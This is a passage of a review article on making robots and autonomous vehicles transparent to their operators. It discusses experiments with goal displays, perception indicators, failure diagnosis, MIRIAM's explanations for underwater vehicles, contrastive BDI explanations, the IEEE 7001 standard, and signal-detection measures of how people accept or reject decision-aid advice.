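Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives a similar example of a search-and-rescue robot hovering over one spot. Hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it is supposed to be returning to base. Lyons, who worked at a US Air Force research office, proposed that robots communicate their purpose, their current task and progress, how they analyze information, and what they know about their surroundings. The paper doesn't test whether operators can use all this information.

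### A robot with six drives

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a display of a real robot's goals. Their robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that searched an enclosed space for people. Its planner chose among six "drives", or possible goals. Each drive had a priority and a releaser, the condition that makes it available. This table lists the drives from highest priority to lowest.

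| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and isn't confirming that it has found a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving but not scanning | Scans ahead |
| Detect Human | It senses heat, is near an obstacle, and has moved far enough since it last found a person | Moves and flashes lights so that the person will move too, which confirms the detection |
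| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors detect something close | Backs up and turns |
| Roam | It isn't sleeping | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

Sleep is a partial exception to this order. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. The robot can sleep only near an obstacle, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of the floor and trip someone.

One drive can interrupt another. If R5 is roaming and senses a warm body close ahead, Detect Human takes over from Roam. If the tracks then jam, Protect Motors takes over from Detect Human. An onlooker sees the robot drive, flash its lights and stop. As with the robot at the doorway, the reason for the stop is unclear, because R5 could be scanning, sleeping or protecting its motors.

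The planner reported each step over Wi-Fi. A program called ABOD3 drew the plan as a diagram and highlighted the active parts in real time. For the experiments, the researchers hid most of the lower levels and left the labelled drives visible. They did not explain the diagram to viewers.

In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around its pen and interacting with a researcher. The video included the display for 23 of them. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science center in Bristol watched the robot itself. A large monitor showed the display to 27 of them. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher in the pen was doing. One researcher marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

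| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, and both differences were statistically significant. In the in-person experiment, the group with the display was eight years younger on average and included more science and engineering graduates, which could have raised its scores. But the online groups were better matched, and the gain there was almost as large.

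Online participants described the robot much better with the display but were not significantly more likely to say they understood its objective, so self-ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

A display could fairly easily influence people's answers on this test. A viewer who saw "Detect Human" light up whenever the lamps flashed had most of the answer to one of the questions. That is a legitimate way to help, but the researchers didn't ask people to predict what R5 would do in a new situation.

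Even when they could see the labels, many people gave poor descriptions. Science and engineering graduates thought that R5 was making a 3D map or looking for certain colors, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket. The display also highlighted Sleep every time the robot went still with its lights off, yet only one online viewer gave sleep as a reason for the stops. This was partly because of the question's wording, since R5 also paused to scan. For the in-person experiment, the researchers reworded the question to mention the lights going out, and six people answered correctly.

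Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) had expected that seeing how the robot worked would make people less inclined to describe it in human terms. Instead, the share who said it was thinking rose from 36% to 65%, according to *What Does the Robot Think?*, an earlier report on the online experiment. The researchers suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. The result was right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.050), and the smaller difference in the in-person experiment was not significant. People who said R5 was thinking also weren't clearly mistaken, since they may have meant only that it was choosing between goals, which it was. The display didn't significantly change how intelligent they thought it was.

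Later work tried other ways to present the same kind of information. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its choices aloud and found a comparable improvement. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) used augmented reality on a phone, which places graphics over the camera's view of the robot. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a study in which a phone overlay showed a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones. People became significantly better at anticipating its behavior and identifying hazards, which is closer to what an operator needs than a good description of the robot. Such displays may also be useful to engineers. In *Robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report that designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

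### What the robot has and hasn't detected

Displaying a robot's drives shows what it is pursuing, but an onlooker may still be wrong about what it has detected. The cognitive scientists Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. People know roughly what another person can see and hear from a given spot. But a robot may have a narrower view than a person or sensors that people lack, and its appearance does not reliably show either.

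Thellman and Ziemke (2020) studied this in *Do You See what I See?* with 155 people and a false-belief test. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot with large eyes, facing two containers. Someone put a ball in one of them, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants glanced at before either arm moved. A glance toward the arm on the ball's new side suggested that the participant thought the robot knew about the move.

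| Setup | What a person in the robot's place would know | Glances that expected the robot to know |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque curtain | Wouldn't see the move | 2 of 13 |
| Transparent curtain | Would see the move | 6 of 10 |
| Opaque curtain, noisy containers | Could work out the move from the sounds | 8 of 8 |

With the opaque curtain, people mostly assumed that the robot's sight was like their own. With the noisy containers, they seem to have thought it had a fairly advanced ability, since the robot would have to recognize each container's sound and use it to work out where the ball was. (The paper's results section names the opposite arm for this test, but it is clear from the discussion that people expected the robot to hear the move.) With the transparent curtain, people were split, so they did not always assume that the robot could do whatever a person can.

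In the third experiment, the same participants continued the two silent-curtain tests, but the robot now behaved in the less expected way, pointing correctly despite the opaque curtain and incorrectly despite the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, and stayed between 69% and 75% after that. This suggests people can adjust quickly when they get clear feedback. But these participants may have learned only that this robot was always right, or always wrong, without forming any view about what it could see. Operators also seldom get such clear feedback on rare faults.

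In the fourth experiment, half the participants read a statement about the robot's abilities before each trial, for example that it could see through things opaque to humans. They predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who read nothing. The difference was significant in the opaque-curtain trial but not overall. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that telling people about a robot's perception may be of limited value. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because only about 38% of trials produced a usable glance and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The robot in the videos also had no working vision, so the study measured people's assumptions about a robot rather than their success with a real one.

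Showing the limits of a robot's vision may work better than describing them. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) used a real Pepper robot. Its camera covers about 54 degrees from side to side, while a person sees more than 180 degrees. Forty-one people wearing augmented reality headsets assembled a toy airplane and judged, for each part or tool, whether the robot could see it and so could hand it to them.

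| What the headset showed | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% |
| Blocks beside the robot's eyes | 71% |
| Panels from its eyes to the table | 81% |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of its view | 95% |

The blocks on the table did best, probably because people didn't have to work out where the robot's line of sight fell. The panels marked what the robot couldn't see, but some people mistook them for beams of light and thought it could see only what was inside them. About 20 people saw each of the two designs that reached the table, always after the other designs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

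People's confidence did not differ between the designs. With no indicator, they rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 but got a third of the judgments wrong. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the hospital staff.

An indicator of this kind also shows only where the robot could detect something. At the doorway, it could show that the door was in view, but the robot might still classify an open door as shut, so the operator would also need to see that classification.

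### Finding out why a robot failed

In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues tested whether people could diagnose a robot's failures by inspecting its beliefs. The robot, Rosie, learns games and tasks from spoken or typed instructions. The 64 participants saw 12 simulated exchanges in which Rosie failed to understand its teacher. In one, the teacher told Rosie that three locations in a line were captured, and Rosie disagreed. Participants chose a reason for each failure from a list and rated their confidence.

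Some failures involved only familiar ideas such as color, and people diagnosed 78% of these without help. Others depended on terms that Rosie represented in its own way, such as "size" or "diagonal", or on definitions that people couldn't guess, such as a location being "captured" if it was below a red block. The researchers compared two aids for these harder failures. One let people ask questions such as what Rosie saw or what "captured" meant. The other labelled the objects on a screen and highlighted those that fitted a term.

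| Aid | Harder failures diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Visual display | 43.7% (not significantly better than none) |
| Question answering | 53.3% |
| Both | 55.5% |

Question answering may have helped because it could give people the definition of "captured". The display showed which objects Rosie counted as captured, but people had to infer the definition. Adding the display to question answering made almost no difference.

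People with both aids still got the harder failures wrong nearly half the time, and Ramaraj writes in *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification* that their mental models were better but still not accurate. Question answering also raised typical confidence from 4 to 5 out of 5, more than 53% accuracy justifies. These failures were misunderstandings about words, and people chose from a list that included the correct answer, whereas a supervisor facing a broken sensor has no list that is sure to contain the cause.

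Explaining what led up to a failure may also help. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of robot explanation, describes research in which non-experts identified failures and solutions best when explanations included both the context and the robot's previous actions. The operator of the robot at the doorway would know where to start looking if the message were "lost its location after a detour around a bed" rather than just "location lost."

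A robot working in another room can also announce its progress. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026), 30 people asked for a drink, a snack or fruit, and a mobile robot went to fetch it from another room. Each person tried two versions. In one, the robot worked and recovered from failures without comment. In the other, a Pepper robot beside the person reported whether the mobile robot was navigating, searching, grasping, recovering from a failure or delivering, and asked permission before the mobile robot tried again.

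With the announcements, people rated their understanding of the robot's behavior at 4.31 out of 5, up from 3.12, and 83% preferred this version. Making the request took about 16 seconds longer, but the total time did not differ significantly. People faced something relevant to the task 85% of the time, up from 16%.

Zhao and colleagues count that attention as a benefit, but it may be a drawback for someone waiting for a bag of chips, and nobody could give 85% of their attention to each of several robots. The study also measured participants' sense of understanding without testing whether they could make correct predictions. Part of the improvement could have come from having a say in the retries, or from Pepper's presence.

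The announced states cover less than the "mental state" in the doorway example. A robot that had classified the door as shut and one that was waiting for a person could both report that they were navigating. The operator could tell from the announcement that the task was still under way, but not why the robot had stopped.

### Should a robot talk about beliefs and goals?

Designers disagree about whether to describe a robot's goals and what it has seen in the language people use for each other. Supporters argue that people already know how to predict behavior from beliefs and goals. An operator who hears that the robot wants to enter the room and believes the door is shut can predict that it will go in once it detects an open door, without knowing anything about laser scanners or planning software.

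People also seem to expect this kind of language from robots. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot for various chores. For a robot that looked almost human, 74% of the explanations referred to mental abilities, mostly perceiving, wanting or thinking. For one that was plainly a machine, 64% still did. Only six of the 1,800 answers mentioned feelings or a choice between alternatives. People appear to use mainly the parts of everyday psychology that help explain an action.

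Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, argue on similar grounds that robots should explain their intentional actions through beliefs and desires, but add that people don't want a full list of them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found that home robots should explain themselves when they do something surprising, and should name the relevant beliefs and intentions.

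Critics worry that once people think of a robot as having beliefs, they will credit it with other human abilities. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Thellman and de Graaf themselves. In one of their experiments, also with 155 people, a person distracted a Pepper robot and moved a ball while the robot was looking away. Nineteen percent of viewers explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. That requires a belief about someone else's mind, which robots arguably don't form. These viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, so the misunderstanding seems to have affected how they dealt with it. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turned down free gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions.

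This evidence is a good reason to take overestimation seriously, but it doesn't show that belief-and-goal language causes it. Participants in the two Pepper experiments overestimated the robot after watching it act, without hearing it talk about its beliefs. Removing the word "believes" from a display probably wouldn't have prevented this. The R5 result comes closer to showing a causal link, since a display of goals made online viewers more likely to say that the robot was thinking, but the same display also made their descriptions more accurate.

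The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Kopecka and Such measured which explanations people expect, and note that these may not be the ones people would find most useful. None of these studies gave one group belief-and-goal language and another technical language, then compared how well each group predicted the robot's behavior.

In *Explainable artificial agents*, Papagni (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that it is ethical to encourage people to attribute intentions to a machine as long as the machine is obviously artificial. Kopecka and Such suggest using language that sounds less human where people are likely to overrate a robot, particularly one that looks human.

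A reasonable compromise is for the robot to report its belief to the operator along with the sensor behind it. "Laser detects a closed door; waiting for it to open" lets the operator predict what the robot will do next. Unlike "I think the door is shut", it also identifies the sensor to suspect if the door is actually open.

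## Underwater vehicles that answer "why"

A supervisor who doubts a report from an autonomous underwater vehicle can't look at a camera or walk over to it, as they could with a hospital robot. The vehicle is uncrewed and might be surveying the seabed several kilometers from the nearest person. Radio barely travels through water, so the vehicle sends its messages as sound. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes these links as slow, short-range and often interrupted. The team's own modems had a maximum range of 3.5 km and carried up to 13.9 kilobits per second. Nobody can steer a vehicle closely over such a link, so it has to work mostly by itself.

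Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) point out in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* that a remote robot is typically just a moving dot on a screen. The operator of an underwater vehicle watches a map that shows its expected path and its last reported position, which may be old. The expected path may also be out of date, because the onboard software can change how it carries out the mission, for example because of currents. If the vehicle leaves its path, the operator can't tell from the map whether it has found a better route or developed a fault.

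Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the software company SeeByte, both in Edinburgh, built a chat window called MIRIAM that runs beside the map. According to *MIRIAM* (2018), a short description of the system, operators can ask about the vehicle's status, plan, earlier activities and arrival times. It also sends unprompted warnings about faults, a low battery or a change of objective. In an earlier study with simulated missions, which Robb and colleagues cite, experienced operators had better situation awareness with the chat and map than with the map alone.

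The first trial with a real vehicle, in a Scottish sea loch, showed that MIRIAM's code for finding vehicles wrongly assumed they would always be available. The researchers had developed MIRIAM with a simulator in which vehicles were always available over Wi-Fi, but the real vehicle was only intermittently available over an acoustic link.

### From an expert's commentary to an answer

MIRIAM does not get its explanations from the vehicle. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, describe how it produces them:

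1. An expert watches videos of missions and says aloud why the vehicle is doing what it does.
2. The researchers turn this commentary into a decision tree, with general reasons near the top and more detailed ones below.
3. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history to find the reasons that could apply.
4. It gives each reason a confidence level based on the data received so far: high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). It then puts the reasons into fixed sentence templates, because customers such as the military prefer wording that doesn't vary.

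Suppose the operator asks, "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" MIRIAM gives two reasons that fit the data, each with medium confidence. The vehicle may be getting a GPS fix before its survey, which improves the survey data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of 5 meters. A little later, MIRIAM reports that the vehicle has reached the survey area. If the operator asks again, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix as the reason, now with high confidence.

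The first answer is useful even though it doesn't settle the question, because the two reasons lead to different predictions. GPS doesn't work underwater, so a vehicle getting a fix will surface, while one moving to its safe depth should level off at 5 meters.

Operators can also ask why something hasn't happened. *Explain Yourself* (2018), a shorter paper by the same researchers, gives the example of an operator who notices the vehicle hasn't had a GPS fix for some time and asks why not. MIRIAM replies that the vehicle isn't allowed to get one while travelling to its next point. Unlike a "why" answer, which explains a single event, this answer gives the operator a rule that also applies to later trips.

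### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues (2013) distinguished the soundness of an explanation from its completeness in a study of a music recommender. Soundness is how accurately the explanation describes the way the system works, and completeness is how much of it the explanation describes. An explanation that simplifies the system is less sound, and one that leaves out some of the causes is less complete.

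In their experiment, the MIRIAM researchers adapted these terms so that a high-soundness answer used the detailed lower levels of the tree and a high-completeness answer gave every reason that might apply. For the spiralling vehicle, a low-soundness answer would say "doing a GPS fix" without mentioning the survey. This answer is shorter but just as true, so the experiment really compared brief answers with detailed ones.

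Twenty-one specialists who worked on software for underwater vehicles took part, including operators and engineers. Each watched three videos of missions in which an operator asked MIRIAM questions. Three groups of seven saw the same missions but different answers. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles worked and of what the vehicles were doing. The overall mental-model score was the average of these two ratings.

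| Average rating | Every reason, briefly | Every reason, in detail | One reason, in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mental-model score (out of 7) | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| How the vehicles work (out of 7) | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| What the vehicles were doing (out of 7) | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Explanations worth reading (out of 7) | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust | 72% | 77% | 68% |

The group that received every reason in brief had significantly higher mental-model scores than the other two. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in whether they found the explanations worth reading. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that specialists found the extra detail redundant, whereas the music listeners, who had no special training, had done best with explanations that were both detailed and complete.

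Giving only one reason caused problems in one video, where MIRIAM's most likely explanation was different the second time the operator asked. People who had seen all the possible reasons were prepared for this, but to the others MIRIAM seemed inconsistent. Even so, by the third video the one-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked, so its disadvantage may not last.

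These results are weaker than the significance tests suggest. The reported test statistic for the overall score is too large for 21 scores that overlap this much, so the analysis probably counted each person's ratings of the three videos as independent. No group went without explanations, so the experiment can't show that explanations helped at all. The scores also measure how well people felt they understood, and these people had already rated their knowledge of the vehicles above 6 out of 7.

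The researchers didn't ask participants to predict the vehicle's behaviour. They could, for example, have stopped a video while the vehicle was spiralling up and asked whether it would surface or level off. They ran no such test, so the experiment is decent evidence about which answers specialists like to read, but not about which answers help them anticipate what the vehicle will do.

### The expert's tree and the vehicle's own reasoning

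Explanations based on an expert's commentary work for any kind of control software, including neural networks that are hard to interpret. Because the expert comes from the same profession as the operators, the explanations also use ideas the operators already have.

But the tree describes what an expert thinks the vehicle is doing, which may differ from how the vehicle decided to do it. Likewise, "high confidence" in MIRIAM means that the data point to one of the expert's reasons, and doesn't measure the vehicle's own certainty. These limitations matter most in abnormal conditions. If a jammed fin made the vehicle spiral and the expert had never seen that happen, the tree could offer only the ordinary reasons. MIRIAM might warn the operator about the fault separately if the vehicle had detected it.

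Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, also worked with SeeByte but learned a decision tree from data on a vehicle's behavior in ten simulated missions. The tree used five facts, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, to identify which of six behaviors the vehicle was carrying out. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston. Their system also lets operators ask "what if" questions about how the vehicle would respond if its situation changed.

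Researchers can measure this tree's error rate, which they can't do for the expert's commentary. In the river trial, the tree's only errors were confusing surveying with travelling, probably because the data didn't fully show when the vehicle switched from one to the other. An operator is quite likely to ask for an explanation at such a moment, so the 99% figure may overstate how well the system works in practice. In one simulated mission, the system gave a false explanation after a survey had started.

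Matching the vehicle's behavior also doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are right. In the case of the false explanation, the tree used three facts to reach its conclusion, but Shapley values, a standard method for dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs, gave all the credit to one of them. So an operator could hear different causes for the same behavior, depending on which method the designers chose.

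### Answers from an agent's own beliefs and goals

A more direct approach is to build the vehicle's software so that its reasons are available. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds beliefs about its situation, has goals, and commits to plans for achieving them. Designers can represent the agent's options as a tree in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it, and eventually into single actions. Some branches have conditions, such as having enough money.

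Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six parts:

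- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in the office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The person probably didn't want to know most of this. People often ask contrastive questions ("why this and not that?"), such as why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. Winikoff's method finds the point in the tree where the two options separate and removes reasons that don't help explain the choice between them. In this case, only two reasons remain, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. The method drops the goal of getting kitchen coffee, for example, because either card would have served that goal.

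Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full ones got longer.

The second test was an online experiment with three groups. One saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analyzed responses from 104 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers.

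| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher with contrastive than full explanations for both systems (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 and 3.67 against 3.17, out of 5) |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher with contrastive than full explanations in one scenario of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher with contrastive than full explanations in two scenarios, and higher with no explanation than a full one in two others |
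| Preferred explanation | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant differences |

Neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce people's confidence in a system. Most differences appeared in only one or two scenarios, and some were close to the threshold of significance, so a few could be due to chance.

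A contrastive answer also depends on choosing the right alternative. In one scenario, a drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew toward a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was only that the drone was flying instead of charging because it hadn't reached the station yet. This was true, but most people would want to know why the drone wasn't guiding the rescuer. People preferred the full explanation, which included the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves. An operator could then ask why the underwater vehicle is surfacing instead of starting its survey.

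In an agent that runs on such a tree, the explanation comes from the same structure as the decision, so it is less likely than an expert's commentary to give a reason the agent never used. It still isn't a complete record, because the basic method infers a preference from the agent's choice of one available option over another. The agent's beliefs can also be false, and a vehicle that wrongly believed its battery was low would give that as its reason. Designers can't easily add this kind of explanation to a vehicle that makes decisions in some other way.

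Like the MIRIAM researchers, Winikoff measured how well people felt they understood the system and did not ask them to predict what it would do. The systems in the scenarios behaved sensibly, so the extra trust was deserved. The experiment doesn't show whether contrastive answers would make people trust a faulty system too much or help them notice the fault.

### The IEEE 7001 transparency standard

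Some of the researchers behind these systems also helped write the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as IEEE 7001, which sets out testable levels of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. Winfield and Booth's colleagues on the paper include Helen Hastie, who worked on MIRIAM, and Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou, who built the display for the R5 robot.

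The standard has separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels for users run from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | Documentation, such as a manual that describes how the system behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation |
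| 3 | An immediate answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An immediate answer to "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide a simulation without a manual. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a user manual alone could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a system "compliant" is misleading unless the designer also gives its level for each group. They suggest choosing levels based on a risk assessment. For a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, they ask only for levels 1 and 2, because it has few behaviors and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

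MIRIAM's "why" answers correspond to level 3, and the later system's "what if" questions correspond to level 4. Level 4 seems especially valuable for abnormal conditions, because an operator could ask before a mission what the vehicle would do if it lost its acoustic link. But the answer may be wrong if the tree was learned from ordinary missions that did not include that situation.

The standard requires information to be honest and meaningful to the person receiving it, but the test for each level is whether the system has the required feature. A vehicle could pass at level 3 even if its operators couldn't use its answers to predict what it would do. At level 4 for accident investigators, the system has to log the reasons for its high-level decisions. Designers and researchers could check the vehicle's answers by comparing this log with what the operator was told at the time.

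Evidence that designers use the standard is thin. The worked examples in Winfield and colleagues' paper are fictional. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021, shortly before the standard came out. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for either a credit-scoring system or a video site's content moderation. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven found it inappropriate. One objected that rejected loan applicants need to know how to improve their chances, not just why the lender refused them. Of the 40 people surveyed, ten said they were likely to provide a level 3 function and 14 a level 4 function.

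These interviews were about loans and videos rather than vehicles, and they took place before most designers could have heard of the standard. Adoption may have increased since then. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents the standard as a complement to the association's ethics certification program, which could give companies a reason to adopt it.

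Designers who aim for the higher levels still have few working systems to copy. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 papers on systems that explain their own behavior. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, and the field had no standard way to evaluate them.

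## Uncrewed-vehicle planning: does transparency help people catch wrong advice?

Researchers who study military decision aids test whether explanations help people notice when a system is wrong, which the underwater-vehicle studies did not do. In their experiments, software recommends a vehicle or plan for a mission, and the operator accepts or rejects the recommendation, which is sometimes wrong. The researchers know which choice was better, so they can score every decision.

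A group at the University of Western Australia has run several of these experiments with much the same task. The operator sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail, and has to choose the better one. Each vehicle has a score for how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols mark conditions such as rain or traffic, and a symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of its scores by a stated amount. A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation as the operator and presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B.

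Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. The aerial vehicle needs 20 minutes and the ground vehicle 25, but a thunderstorm on the flight path adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it will recommend the aerial vehicle. An operator can catch the mistake by working through the map, but that is most of the work the Recommender was supposed to save. Seeing how it reached its answer could make the check quicker.

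### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model, known as SAT, of what an operator needs to see. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. The examples below come from early experiments described in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017).

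| Level | What the operator learns about the aid | What the screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | A basic plan: "A1 sector search on friendly boat" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | Text and a chart showing how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities affected the choice |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, their likelihood and its uncertainty | "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest"; "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" |

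Level 1 covers both physical state, such as a vehicle's location, and goals and plans. Levels 2 and 3 are almost entirely about the machine's "mental state". Designers can leave out a level. For example, an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust, because seeing how an unreliable aid works should make people trust it less. Transparency is meant to help operators accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice.

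*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test. Participants played the operator of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle and chose between two plans from a software agent, which recommended one. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the agent's reasons accepted its right advice 87% of the time, 11% more than people who saw only the basic plan. Adding information about uncertainty raised the figure to 89%, which was not a significant further gain. Trust, however, rose only when the screen showed uncertainty. Response time and workload did not change significantly.

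This result was encouraging, but an operator who accepted everything would also accept 100% of the right advice. To find out whether transparency helps people catch mistakes, researchers have to measure separately how often operators reject wrong advice.

### Hits, correct rejections, sensitivity and bias

Researchers classify responses to advice using terms from signal detection theory. Accepting right advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection, and accepting it is a false alarm.

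In a hypothetical example, an operator completes 200 missions with a plain screen and 200 with a screen that shows the aid's reasons. In each set, the advice is right on 150 missions (75%) and wrong on 50.

| | Plain screen | Screen with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 150 | 120 (80%) | 135 (90%) |
| Correct rejections, out of 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Right choices, out of 200 | 150 (75%) | 165 (82.5%) |
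| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.51 |

The operator makes 15 more right choices when the screen shows reasons, all from accepting more of the correct recommendations. The operator accepts 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations on both screens. With the plain screen, the operator makes only as many right choices as someone who accepts every recommendation.

Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong advice. Bias measures how inclined they are to accept advice of either kind, with more negative values meaning more inclined. The formulas are

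*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(90%) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. This operator's false-alarm rate is 40% on both screens, and z(40%) is −0.25. Sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 with the plain screen and 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 with the screen that shows reasons.

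Sensitivity can rise without the operator catching more errors if the operator also becomes more willing to accept advice. If bias had stayed at −0.29, the same gain in sensitivity would have produced about 86% hits and 68% correct rejections, and the operator would have caught 34 errors instead of 30. So transparency can "improve sensitivity" or "improve accuracy" without helping people catch more mistakes.

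### The 2024 experiment

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found nearly the same pattern in real data. They tested 131 undergraduates on the Western Australian task. Each student completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each and feedback after every one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and the instructions warned that it was "only reasonably reliable".

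For half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each score. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with bar graphs of its calculations. Each bar had symbols above it for the conditions the Recommender had counted, with the amounts it had added or subtracted. If the Recommender had left out a thunderstorm, the graph would have no storm symbol, and if it had miscalculated the storm's effect, the symbol would have the wrong number. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions with right advice, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they saw an error.

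The researchers also tested confidence labels. For 67 of the students, each recommendation had a label showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned that the labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the advice was right at exactly those rates. The other 64 saw no labels.

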